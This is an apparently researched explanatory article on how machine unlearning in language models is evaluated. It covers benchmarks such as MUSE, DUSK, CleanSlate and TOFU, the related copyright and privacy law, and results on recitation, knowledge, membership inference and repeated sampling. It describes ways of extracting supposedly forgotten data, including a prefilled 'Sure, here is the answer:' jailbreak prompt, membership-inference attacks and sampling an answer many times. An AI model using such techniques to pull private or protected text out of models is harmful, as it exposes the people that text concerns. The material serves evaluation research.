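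The task vectors that Batorski and colleagues tested on the MUSE books are a stronger case. The regurgitation score barely moved, from 99.6 to 99.3, while the knowledge score fell from 58.3 to 35.6. Almost 100% of the recitation remained, but only 23% of the knowledge did. The retained score fell by only 4.5 points, so the model had not simply become bad at answering questions.

It is unclear how far to trust this result. In the original MUSE experiments, task vectors left 77% of the knowledge of the same books. On the news articles, Batorski and colleagues' task vectors raised the regurgitation score from 58.3 to 77.4, so the model recited the articles better after unlearning than before. Task vectors are supposed to lower this score, which suggests the settings were far from ideal.

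In the same paper, the knowledge score for the books also fell without any unlearning. The researchers compressed the target model by rounding its weights to 4 bits each. Its regurgitation score dropped only from 99.6 to 94.5, but its knowledge score dropped from 58.3 to 36.2, nearly the same as with task vectors. The two cases are not identical, because the retained score fell further than with task vectors, from 67.0 to 50.6. Still, the target model had memorized the novels so thoroughly that a disturbance could disrupt its answers while barely affecting its recitation.

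This may also help explain why the reverse case has appeared on the books and not on the news. When a model gives nearly every correct word a probability close to 1, those probabilities can fall considerably before greedy decoding chooses a different word. Its answers to questions, which were not part of its training, may go wrong after a smaller drop. The news model could recite its articles only partially even before unlearning, so its recitation was easier to disrupt.

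Batorski and Swoboda report a milder reversal. They took a loss function that EvoMU had found for TOFU, where the forget set consists of questions and answers, and applied it unchanged to MUSE:

| | Regurgitation left | Knowledge left | Retained score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | 57% | 104% | 54.3 → 50.5 |
| **Books** | 30% | −2% | 67.0 → 46.8 |

On the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the retrained model on the questions but could still recite part of the text. Its score on the retain set also fell by 20 points, so the drop in knowledge was probably not specific to the books. On the news, the same loss function cut recitation by almost half but did not reduce knowledge.

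## Should the facts go along with the words?

Researchers agree that an unlearned model should not recite the documents in the forget set, but they disagree about what it should still know. Benchmark designers have chosen three different aims, so the same pair of scores can count as a success on one benchmark and a failure on another. Each aim requires something different of the unlearned model:

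| Aim | Recites the document | Knows facts found only in it | Knows facts also found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove the words and the facts** | No | No | No |
| **Remove only the words** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Match the retrained model** | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the accordion story were a true news report, and the retain set included a town website that listed Desmond Fyle's shop in Tarnow Falls. A model that matched one retrained on only the retain set could still name the town, but not the repair's four-dollar price.

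### Removing both

MUSE is based on data owners' expectation that the model will neither reproduce their text nor know what is in it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe MUSE the same way in the first version of DUSK, a later benchmark with a different aim.

Removing both the text and the facts makes the most sense for private documents. A patient whose hospital letter was in the training data gains little if the model stops quoting the letter but still names her illness when asked. The General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a home address is personal data however a model words it. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, but none depends on whether the model repeats the original sentence.

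A newspaper may also want both the words and the facts removed for commercial reasons, since people have less reason to read an exclusive report if a chatbot can answer questions about it. Copyright law offers less support for removing the facts, because it does not normally cover knowledge. Zare Zade and colleagues nonetheless describe a lower score on MUSE's knowledge test as better removal of "copyrighted or sensitive knowledge".

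MUSE's scoring is also less strict than its stated aim, because it uses the retrained model as the standard. But MUSE gives only one knowledge score for the forget set, which combines facts found only in the forgotten documents with facts that a model could have learned from the retain set.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves the facts free for anyone to use. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that a magazine had infringed copyright by printing passages from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, although it was free to report the facts in them. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Court allowed a company to copy names and numbers from another company's telephone directory because they were facts.

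Novels are harder to fit under this rule because their authors invented the "facts". In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a US appeals court ruled that a book of trivia questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, since the questions were about things the show's writers had made up. A knowledge test on Harry Potter uses much the same kind of question. The ruling doesn't mean that a model infringes copyright whenever it names Harry's best friends, but the argument for keeping the facts is stronger for news than for fiction.

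GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a regional court in Munich (LG München I) ruled that a language model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it. The judges compared the lyrics with the model's responses to simple prompts, which is similar to a regurgitation test, and found that the model had memorized them. According to PwC's *LG München*, they distinguished between a model that takes only information from its training data and one whose parameters contain the data in full.

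LG München I (2025) also held OpenAI responsible for what its models wrote in response to simple prompts, but noted that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output. An evaluator who tries a thousand variations of a prompt may therefore find copying that this court would not hold the developer responsible for.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from storing, in Germany, five musical works and the chorus of a sixth as model parameters. GEMA's staff and lawyers had obtained the disputed recordings by entering the original lyrics with a title and a style, in one case 176 times with the same prompt. GEMA said it then picked the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared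 the model to a compressed JPEG or MP3 file and contradicted an earlier UK ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

Neither German ruling was final in the latest reports. The OpenAI judgment was under appeal on August 19, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and Suno could still appeal as of September 7. If higher courts agree that a memorized text is a copy inside the model, developers may have to do more than stop the model from writing the text out.

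### Removing only the words

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoTaEval, the first benchmark for preventing a model from reproducing a text while keeping its knowledge of the facts. In the paper's scenario, a copyright owner gives a developer a list of protected texts. The developer must stop the model from writing anything too similar to them, but the model should still answer questions about the facts they contain.

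Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on CNN articles to make it memorize them. They scored the regurgitation test with eight measures of exact copying, near copying and similarity of meaning. They combined these into a win rate, the probability that a method beats another on a randomly chosen article and measure, with the other method also chosen at random. They scored the knowledge test by the words each answer shared with the expected one.

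They tested four unlearning methods and several ways of blocking copied text without retraining. One of the blocking methods was an instruction not to violate copyright. Another, MemFree, picks a different token whenever the next one would complete a sequence found in a protected text. A third, R-CAD, looks up the protected text and makes the model less likely to produce the words that text suggests.

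| | Win rate at avoiding copying | Questions about protected articles | Questions about other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| **Instruction not to copy** | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| **MemFree** | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| **R-CAD** | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| **Gradient ascent** | 30.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| **Gradient difference** | 64.1 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| **Gradient ascent, drift penalty** | 61.4 | 16.9 | 15.9 |
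| **Preference optimization** | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

No method did well on everything. With MemFree, the model often passed the check by adding a space or misspelling a word. R-CAD halved the model's speed, and its knowledge score is valid only if a question does not trigger the lookup. When Wei and colleagues supplied the protected article every time, the score fell to 5.7.

Three of the four unlearning methods had the highest win rates, but all four lowered the knowledge scores by about 30–60%. Wei and colleagues conclude that these methods damage factual knowledge from the protected articles. But the scores for other articles fell by nearly the same amount, and by slightly more with gradient ascent and preference optimization. The models had probably become worse at answering questions about news in general, so the results don't show that removing an article's wording must also remove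 its facts.

Some later results come much closer to what Wei and colleagues wanted. In Zare Zade and colleagues' experiments, the SimNPO model stopped reciting the Harry Potter books but kept almost everything else it had learned from them. This is nearly ideal if unlearning should remove only the words, but a failure if it should remove the facts too.

### Teaching a model to paraphrase

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce copying in general, without a list of protected texts. For their method, ParaPO, they gave a model the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each one. They then trained the original model to prefer the paraphrase, using the loss

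−log σ( β log[p(y) / p₀(y)] − β log[p(x) / p₀(x)] )

Here x is the memorized passage and y is the paraphrase. The model now gives a text probability p, and before this training it gave the text probability p₀. β is a setting, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the passage. Unlike NPO, ParaPO gives the model the paraphrase to write instead.

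The first two columns show the percentage of passages that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced. The others show its scores on MMLU and on reciting famous openings when asked for them by title:

| | Book passages | Web passages | General knowledge | Famous openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 15.6 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| **Gradient ascent on the books** | 0.4 | 28.2 | 63.9 | 17.0 |
| **NPO on the books** | 0.0 | 28.3 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
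| **ParaPO** | 1.6 | 21.6 | 61.2 | 1.5 |

ParaPO nearly stopped the model from reciting books, even though ParaPO's training data included none of the test passages. But the model also lost the ability to recite famous openings on request, which many users would want to keep.

Chen and colleagues then trained a chat model to copy or paraphrase depending on an instruction. It recited 27.5% of the famous openings when allowed to copy, almost the same as the 28.0% before training. When it was told not to copy, the share of web passages it reproduced fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. Since the model could still recite the openings, the wording was still in its weights, so this kind of training might not satisfy a court that treats a memorized text as a copy. It is also unclear whether the facts survive ParaPO, because Chen and colleagues measured general knowledge and did not ask about the passages the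 model had stopped reciting.

### Finding all the copies

A request to remove a song's lyrics may involve many documents. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of training data for the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found parts of them in at least 147 documents. Matching five-word sequences covered 94.2% of the lyrics, and matching 25-word sequences covered 56.4%. They also found the lyrics in a computer program, a newspaper article about a flash mob and a sandwich review.

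Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books. For each model, the researchers chose 50 works that it could partly recite and tried to stop it from reciting them without affecting the rest. They counted a 100-character passage as recitable if the model, given the preceding 100 characters, assigned it a probability of at least 0.1%. They also wrote 12,088 questions about the works' contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, because a model should still be able to answer them after it stops reciting the work.

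The researchers built some of the forget sets with a standard keyword search of training data, and others directly from the passages used in the test. The second approach isn't realistic, but it shows what happens when finding the text is no longer a problem. These are averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Forget set and method | Fewer recitable passages: requested works | Fewer recitable passages: other works | Change on questions about the works | Change on general tests |
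|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyword search, SimNPO** | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| **Keyword search, UNDIAL** | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 points | −1.3 points |
| **Keyword search, RMU** | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 points | −12.7 points |
| **Test passages, SimNPO** | 100% | 84.9% | −9.6 points | −5.1 points |
| **Test passages, UNDIAL** | 100% | 84.1% | −2.6 points | +0.1 points |
| **Test passages, RMU** | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 points | −5.9 points |

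UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words it should forget. It almost eliminated recitation of the works chosen for suppression and had little effect on answers to factual questions, but it also removed more than four fifths of the recitable passages in other works. For these models, suppressing one work's text without affecting the text of others was harder than suppressing text without affecting facts.

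The factual questions appear to cover the whole collection, but each request included only 50 of its 4,666 works, so a small overall drop in the factual score could hide a large loss of knowledge about those 50. The drop also varied between models. With SimNPO and the test passages, the score fell by 21.9 points for Qwen3 8B but only 1.0 point for OLMo 3 7B.

### Removing only what retraining would remove

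In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning should preserve facts that other documents support. In their hypothetical example, a *New York Times* article in the forget set contains the sentence "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday", while a Wikipedia article in the retain set mentions only a strong tremor in the Japanese capital early that week. Removing the news article should not make the model forget that an earthquake struck Tokyo.

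An unlearned model should keep the facts that the retrained model learns. The retrained model learns about the earthquake from Wikipedia, so an unlearned model that can't answer questions about it has forgotten too much. But this Wikipedia sentence does not give the magnitude. If no other retained document does either, the retrained model would not learn the figure of 6.2, and the unlearned model should not retain it. An evaluator only has to decide whether a model could have learned a fact without the forget set, not who owns the fact or how famous it is.

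This also fits the way publishers make requests. Jeung and colleagues note that copyright complaints usually name particular documents rather than individual facts.

### How DUSK works

In real training data, it is hard to tell which facts appear in more than one document. Jeung and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent 120 professors and write 20 questions and answers about each, on details such as birthplace, department, email address, religion and hobby. Early versions had too many Canadians and too many people appointed in 2010, so the researchers specified nationalities, religions and dates.

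GPT-4 then turned the answers into profiles of at least 300 words in five styles: a chronological account, a magazine feature, an interview, a news report with the main facts first, and a numbered list. For example, the magazine feature says one professor "finds solace in the art of Ikebana", or Japanese flower arranging, while the numbered list gives this hobby under "Personal Interests". Ten annotators with doctoral-level training checked that the profiles contained no outside facts.

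The researchers arranged the profiles into five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time. The other 60 each appear in only one document, 12 per document. That document profiles them in all five styles, so every professor has the same number of profiles. One document becomes the forget set and the other four the retain set. Half of the profiles in the forget set are therefore about people whose details the model should keep.

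The knowledge test has separate questions for facts found only in the forgotten document, in all five documents, and only in the retain set. The regurgitation test covers the whole forgotten document, because the model should not be able to recite any of its text, even passages whose facts it should still know.

### What happened on DUSK

Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents and applied nine unlearning methods. One of these, which they call TAU, uses gradient ascent on the most strongly memorized passages and then subtracts a task vector. All the scores below are ROUGE-L, out of 100:

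| | Recitation | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target model** | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| **Retrained model** | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| **Gradient ascent** | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| **Gradient ascent, retain training** | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| **Gradient ascent, drift penalty** | 27.1 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
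| **NPO** | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| **NPO, retain training** | 29.9 | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 |
| **NPO, drift penalty** | 29.7 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| **RMU** | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| **Task vectors** | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| **TAU** | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

Seven of the nine methods brought recitation below the retrained model's level. None came close to the retrained model's level on facts found only in the forgotten document. The methods left between 24% and 63% of the knowledge of these facts that the target model had gained from the document.

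Every method also removed a large part of the shared facts, although four other documents still supported them. Scores on these facts fell from 98.6 to between 33.5 and 74.0. Relative to the retrained model, eight of the nine methods damaged shared facts more than facts found only in the retain set. This makes sense because the shared facts also appear in the text that the methods target.

TAU shows why a single question set would be misleading. The model lost about two thirds of the shared facts, which it should have kept, and still answered more than a quarter of the questions about facts it should have forgotten. An evaluator who mixed the two kinds of questions might take the loss of shared facts as a sign that the model had forgotten the document well.

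Scores on six general tests fell by less than five points in every case, from 40.6 for the retrained model to a low of 35.8. An evaluator who used only general tests like these would miss most of the loss of shared knowledge.

In gradient ascent with retain training, raising the weight on the retain set from 0.5 to 2 preserved more of the shared facts, but raising it to 5 made little further difference. Higher weights also preserved more of the facts that the model was supposed to forget.

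Each method ran until the end of the first pass in which the score on facts found only in the retain set fell below 70. This rule was meant to make the comparison fair, but the final scores on those facts ranged from 50.7 to 69.6, so some methods had done much more damage than others.

Two further experiments gave similar results for facts. When the forget set contained two documents, the score on facts found only in those documents fell from 88.2 to between 26.8 and 45.9, compared with 10.3 for the retrained model. With Qwen 2.5 7B and one forgotten document, the score fell from 98.6 to between 21.1 and 60.0, compared with 14.9. The methods were less successful at removing the wording from Qwen. Only three of the nine brought recitation down to the retrained model's level, and task vectors left 69% of the original gain.

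DUSK also includes a test based on membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Jeung and colleagues measured how well this separated the forgotten document from profiles of 120 professors that no model had seen. They then compared the result, called AUC, with that of the retrained model:

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

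A value near 0% means that the unlearned model treats the document much as the retrained one does. Negative values indicate under-unlearning (too much trace of the document remains), and positive values indicate over-unlearning (the document is abnormally suppressed). None of the methods came within 5% of zero. NPO used alone scored −45% and RMU −99%, while the other seven ranged from 21% to 194%. In a similar comparison for the retain set, only RMU stayed close to normal, with a deviation of 0.1%, but it had also barely changed how the model treated the document it was meant to forget.

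Jeung and colleagues argue that methods are unlikely to work on real data if they fail on such clean data. This may be too pessimistic for well-known facts. An earthquake might appear in hundreds of retained articles rather than four, which could make the model's knowledge of it harder to damage.

### When retraining removes too little

A retrained model can still know things that a requester wants removed. DUSK's shared facts include the professors' email addresses and religions. If the professors were real and a publisher asked for one document to be removed, the model could reasonably keep what it had learned from the other four. But if one of the professors made the request, she would probably want her details removed from all five, and DUSK would reward the model for keeping the shared facts she wanted gone.

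One solution is to put every document that mentions her details into the forget set. The retrained model would then not learn them, and could serve as the standard again. But those documents are hard to find. For a song, removing the official lyrics would leave copies in forum posts and reviews, and a model retrained on those might still recite the chorus.

Even a thorough search for copies may not be enough to stop a model from reciting a text. Jha and colleagues cite earlier research in which models completed texts word for word after researchers had removed exact matches from the training data. A new song can also quote text that was already in the training data. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the researchers' collection was complete, but it quotes a poem from 1910, so seven-word matches covered about 20% of its lyrics. Retraining without the song could not remove those words,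 because the model had never trained on the song.

Someone who still wants the model to stop producing the text is asking for a change that retraining would not bring about. Yoon, Jun and No would not call that change unlearning. A developer may have good reason to make it anyway, especially to protect a person's privacy. The case is weaker when a publisher asks, since removing shared facts would also remove what the model legitimately learned from other publishers' documents.

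## Does passing both tests mean the document is gone?

No, passing both tests shows only that the model did not reveal the document in response to those tests' prompts. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls this "behavioral forgetting" and distinguishes it from the stronger goal of making the information inaccessible. The paper does not claim that tests can establish the stronger goal. It recommends looking for the same information in other ways and checking whether the forgetting holds.

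### Passing because of damage

The easiest way to make a model pass both tests is to ruin it. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO did this in MUSE, but the damage shows in the models' scores of 0 on questions about the retain set.

That check can miss narrower damage. In the SemEval competition, the team SHA256 scored 0.964 on a combined measure of all the forget-set and retain-set tests, so its 7-billion-parameter model had forgotten and kept almost exactly the documents it was supposed to. Its overall score of 0.711 would have beaten the winner's 0.706. But its accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, was only 0.275, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four choices. Ramakrishna and colleagues disqualified the entry because they required at least 0.371, three quarters of the target model's score.

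The winning team, AILS-NTUA, met that requirement, although its model's MMLU score fell from 0.494 to 0.443. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the model also produced garbage in response to some prompts.

The second-placed team described similar damage to its own model in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When asked for the email address of Lorette Fuchsia, an invented person in the forget set, the model answered "6 6 6 6" and so on. It gave the same answer when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 common-knowledge questions worded like those about the forget set, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Yet it scored 0.480 on MMLU, close to the target model's score, perhaps because a multiple-choice exam only requires the model to pick a letter.

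Xu and colleagues blame the training, which penalized the original answers without showing the model what to write instead. The invented biographies are full of phone numbers and other digits, so repeating a digit was an easy way to avoid the penalty. A retrained model would probably guess an address in the format that all LUME addresses share.

### Traces in the loss

Someone may be able to tell that a document was in the training data even if the model reveals none of its contents. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing a disease. An outsider who can tell that the model was trained on a patient's record can link the patient to the disease.

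To test for this, an evaluator calculates the model's loss on forgotten documents and on similar documents that it never trained on. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten document has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. It is close to 1 for a model that has memorized the forget set, and about 0.5 for a model that treats both groups alike. For SemEval, Ramakrishna and colleagues compared forgotten Wikipedia biographies with unseen ones and converted the AUC into a score:

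MIA score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

MIA stands for "membership inference attack". An AUC of 0.5 gives a perfect score of 1, while an AUC of 0 or 1 gives a score of 0. An AUC of 1 means the model predicts every forgotten biography more easily than every unseen one, so unlearning has not removed the traces. An AUC of 0 means it predicts every forgotten biography less easily than every unseen one, which would not happen if it had never trained on the forgotten ones. An outsider could pick out the forgotten biographies equally well in both cases.

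ZJUKLAB's model scored at least 0.98 on every forget-set test in the competition but only 0.048 on this measure. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that some of the information remained in the model's parameters. The score alone can't show this, because 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024.

The team's own experiments with the two models it merged point to the second possibility. The first column combines all the forget-set and retain-set tests:

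| | Combined tests | AUC | MIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that forgot too much** | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| **Model that forgot too little** | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 |
| **Merged model, team's own test** | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 |
| **Merged model, competition** | 0.944 | Not published | 0.048 |

ZJUKLAB's competition result looks much like that of the model that forgot too much, so its low score probably reflects excessive suppression, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Xu and colleagues suggest that differences between the public and private documents may explain why the same method did so much worse in the competition.

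The merged model that scored 0.997 answered questions with strings of sixes. Its nearly perfect score means only that its losses on the two groups of biographies were similar.

Most SemEval teams had MIA scores near 0 on the larger model, and only three scored high. But an AUC of 0.5 is not always the right target, because the forgotten and unseen documents may differ slightly to begin with. The retrained model for MUSE's news articles had an AUC of 0.47, which would give it an MIA score of 0.94. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring privacy leakage relative to the retrained model, as DUSK does.

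Passing both tests is weak evidence that these traces are gone. Of the ten MUSE models that passed both, none had privacy leakage within 5% of zero. Leakage was positive for all four models tested on the news articles, indicating over-unlearning, and negative for all six tested on the books, indicating that traces remained. NPO with a drift penalty, the least damaged of the ten, had leakage of −43.5% on the books, compared with −57.5% before unlearning.

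Plain gradient ascent on the news articles came closest to zero, at 5.2%, and that model scored 0 on every question. A model that is bad at predicting all text may predict forgotten and unseen articles equally badly, so damage can help it pass this test too.

*OpenUnlearning* reports a similar pattern on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Its forgetting score combines four measures of memorization, and its privacy score combines four membership-inference tests:

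| | Forgetting | Privacy | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrained model** | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **SimNPO** | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| **NPO** | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| **Gradient difference** | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Gradient difference removed the most and had the worst privacy score. SimNPO nearly matched the retrained model on forgetting and usefulness, but membership inference could still distinguish them.

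### One answer per question

Both tests usually score a single answer per prompt, produced by greedy decoding. Commercial chatbots typically choose words partly at random, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone asks k times and keeps the most revealing answer:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k) ]

S₁ to S_k are the scores of k randomly generated answers, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, and E is the average over many such sets of answers. To estimate it, the researchers generate 200 answers to each question and average over every possible selection of k. If an answer can only be right or wrong, and c of n answers are right, the estimate is

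1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of the 200 answers name the town in the accordion story. A single attempt then has a 1% chance of revealing it, but 128 attempts have an 87% chance.

How much leaks over repeated attempts depends on how randomly the model chooses its words. A setting called temperature makes unlikely words more or less probable, and another called top-p restricts the choice to the most probable words that together reach a probability of p. On TOFU, top-p had the larger effect. With top-p at 0.2, leakage hardly rose with more attempts, even at a high temperature, but with top-p at 1, which allows every word, it rose even at a low temperature.

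The next table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with both settings at 1. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one:

| | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target model** | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| **Retrained model** | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| **Gradient difference** | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| **NPO** | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
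| **BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO** | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| **RULE with gradient difference** | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting. NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 supports this less than it seems to, because the retrained model, which had never trained on the forgotten authors, also rose from 0.169 to 0.622. Much of NPO's increase must therefore come from lucky guesses or lenient marking.

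Measured against the retrained model, NPO still left some of what the target model had gained from the forget set: 31% with one answer and 47% with 128. Repeated sampling exposed knowledge that a single answer had missed, though far less than the raw scores suggest.

The researchers also describe how quickly leakage grows with the formula 1 − L_k = (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ), where L_k is the leakage after k answers and a larger γ means faster growth. γ was 0.359 for the target model, 0.223 for NPO and 0.155 for the retrained model. Each doubling of the number of answers therefore reduces the unleaked portion by about 22%, 14% and 10%, respectively.

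A guess can easily look like a leak. One MUSE question is about the number of the bus route that will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. With greedy decoding, the NPO model produced irrelevant text about debris, but at least one of 64 randomly sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. The retrained model also gave 669 in one of its 64 answers, presumably because the question contains a similar number. Across the MUSE news questions, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, and the target model's rose from 0.38 to 0.97.

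RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set, and repeats the process. On TOFU, it reduced leakage to far below the level of the retrained model, which never learned the facts. The retrained model guesses a fact within 128 attempts 62% of the time, while the model unlearned with RULE almost never does, so RULE probably over-unlearned the facts.

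Sampled answers also don't show whether a model has forgotten the material or been damaged. When asked about hazardous biology, another model unlearned with NPO revealed nothing in its written answers because they were gibberish.

### Related text

A model may still handle related text well even if the document appears forgotten on every test. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested this with fan fiction. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training. They scored the fan fiction with Min-K% Prob, a membership-inference measure based on the least probable words in a passage. Sentences that were less similar to the novel seemed less forgotten.

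They then developed an automatic way to write related sentences. They train a copy of the model further on the forget set and have it rephrase sentences repeatedly, favouring words that the extra training made more likely. As it rephrases, they also push the sentences away from the forget set in embedding space, where the model represents text as lists of numbers. They keep a sentence only if it reads fluently, became clearly more probable after the extra training, and is at least 1.5 times as far from its nearest neighbours in the forget set as those texts typically are from each other.

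Jia and colleagues made 100 such sentences for each combination of three model families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr) and three forget sets. They unlearned each forget set with NPO and with RMU, then applied seven measures of forgetting to both the original and the related text. They called a measure inconsistent if its average scores on the two differed by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 comparisons, or 61.1%:

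| Forget set | Related text seemed less forgotten | Related text seemed more forgotten | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fantasy novel** | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| **Toxic comments** | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| **Hazardous biology** | 15 | 7 | 20 |

The researchers deliberately chose distant sentences, and for most measures the differences grew as they required more distance, so the 61.1% does not estimate how often unlearning fails on ordinary related text. None of the seven measures involves asking the model questions. Three are forms of membership inference, and the closest to a regurgitation test uses specially optimized prompts to make the model reproduce a sentence. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about models that pass both tests.

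Its conclusion also depends on whether a model should forget text derived from a document. Jia and colleagues argue that people who remove a novel for copyright reasons, or hazardous material for safety, want the model to lose both the text and what it learned from it. This is reasonable for hazardous material, since a dangerous method is still dangerous when reworded.

The argument is weaker for novels. The researchers did not unlearn the fan fiction in the model's training data, so a model retrained without the novel would still have learned from it. The automatically written sentences became more probable after training on the forget set, so the model could have learned their content there, but it could also have learned it elsewhere. A retrained model could have distinguished between these possibilities, but Jia and colleagues did not use one because they consider retraining too expensive.

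*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that a model should keep knowledge closely related to the forget set, and checks whether unlearning has damaged that knowledge. A model that forgets a novel but still writes good fan fiction does well by this standard, though it does badly by Jia and colleagues'.

Whether a fact survives unlearning may also depend on how it connects to other facts. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that questions touching many connected facts drew out more supposedly forgotten knowledge after one unlearning method and less after another.

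### Which measures deserve trust?

*OpenUnlearning* tested 12 measures of forgetting on TOFU, using more than 450 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. To test the measures' faithfulness, the researchers trained 30 models on data containing the facts to be forgotten, such as biographies, questions and paraphrases, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They then checked how well each measure separated the two groups.

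To test how robust each measure was, they used about 400 unlearned models, excluding any that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness. For each measure, they kept only the models whose scores indicated forgetting, then tried to reverse that result in two ways. They rounded the weights to 4 bits, which adds no information about the forget set, and checked whether the score went back up. They also trained the models on the forget set again and checked whether the score recovered faster than it did for a retrained model.

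Two of the measures come from research on recitation. Exact memorization is the share of the expected answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the question and all the answer's earlier tokens. Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. The other measures include the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of a correct answer and a similar wrong one, and jailbreak ROUGE, which scores the model's answer when the opening "Sure, here is the answer:" is supplied.

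| | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraction strength** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| **Exact memorization** | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| **Truth ratio** | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| **Probability of a paraphrased answer** | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| **ROUGE with paraphrases** | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| **Probability of the answer** | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
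| **ROUGE** | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| **Jailbreak ROUGE** | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| **Four membership-inference measures** | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

The two completion-based measures came first and second. ROUGE, which compares a freely written answer with the expected one, came eighth. Its faithfulness of 0.79 means that, when one model learned the facts and the other did not, ROUGE ranks about one in five such pairs in the wrong order.

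A TOFU question quoted by Reisizadeh and colleagues shows why. It asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date, and the expected answer is a sentence that repeats the birthplace and date before naming Moshe Ben-David. The retrained model gave a similar sentence but named "Amos Golan". The name was the only new fact in the answer, and the model got it wrong, yet its answer contains 10 of the 13 expected words in the right order, for a recall of 0.77. MUSE's expected answers are mostly shorter, so repeated wording should raise the scores of wrong answers less there.

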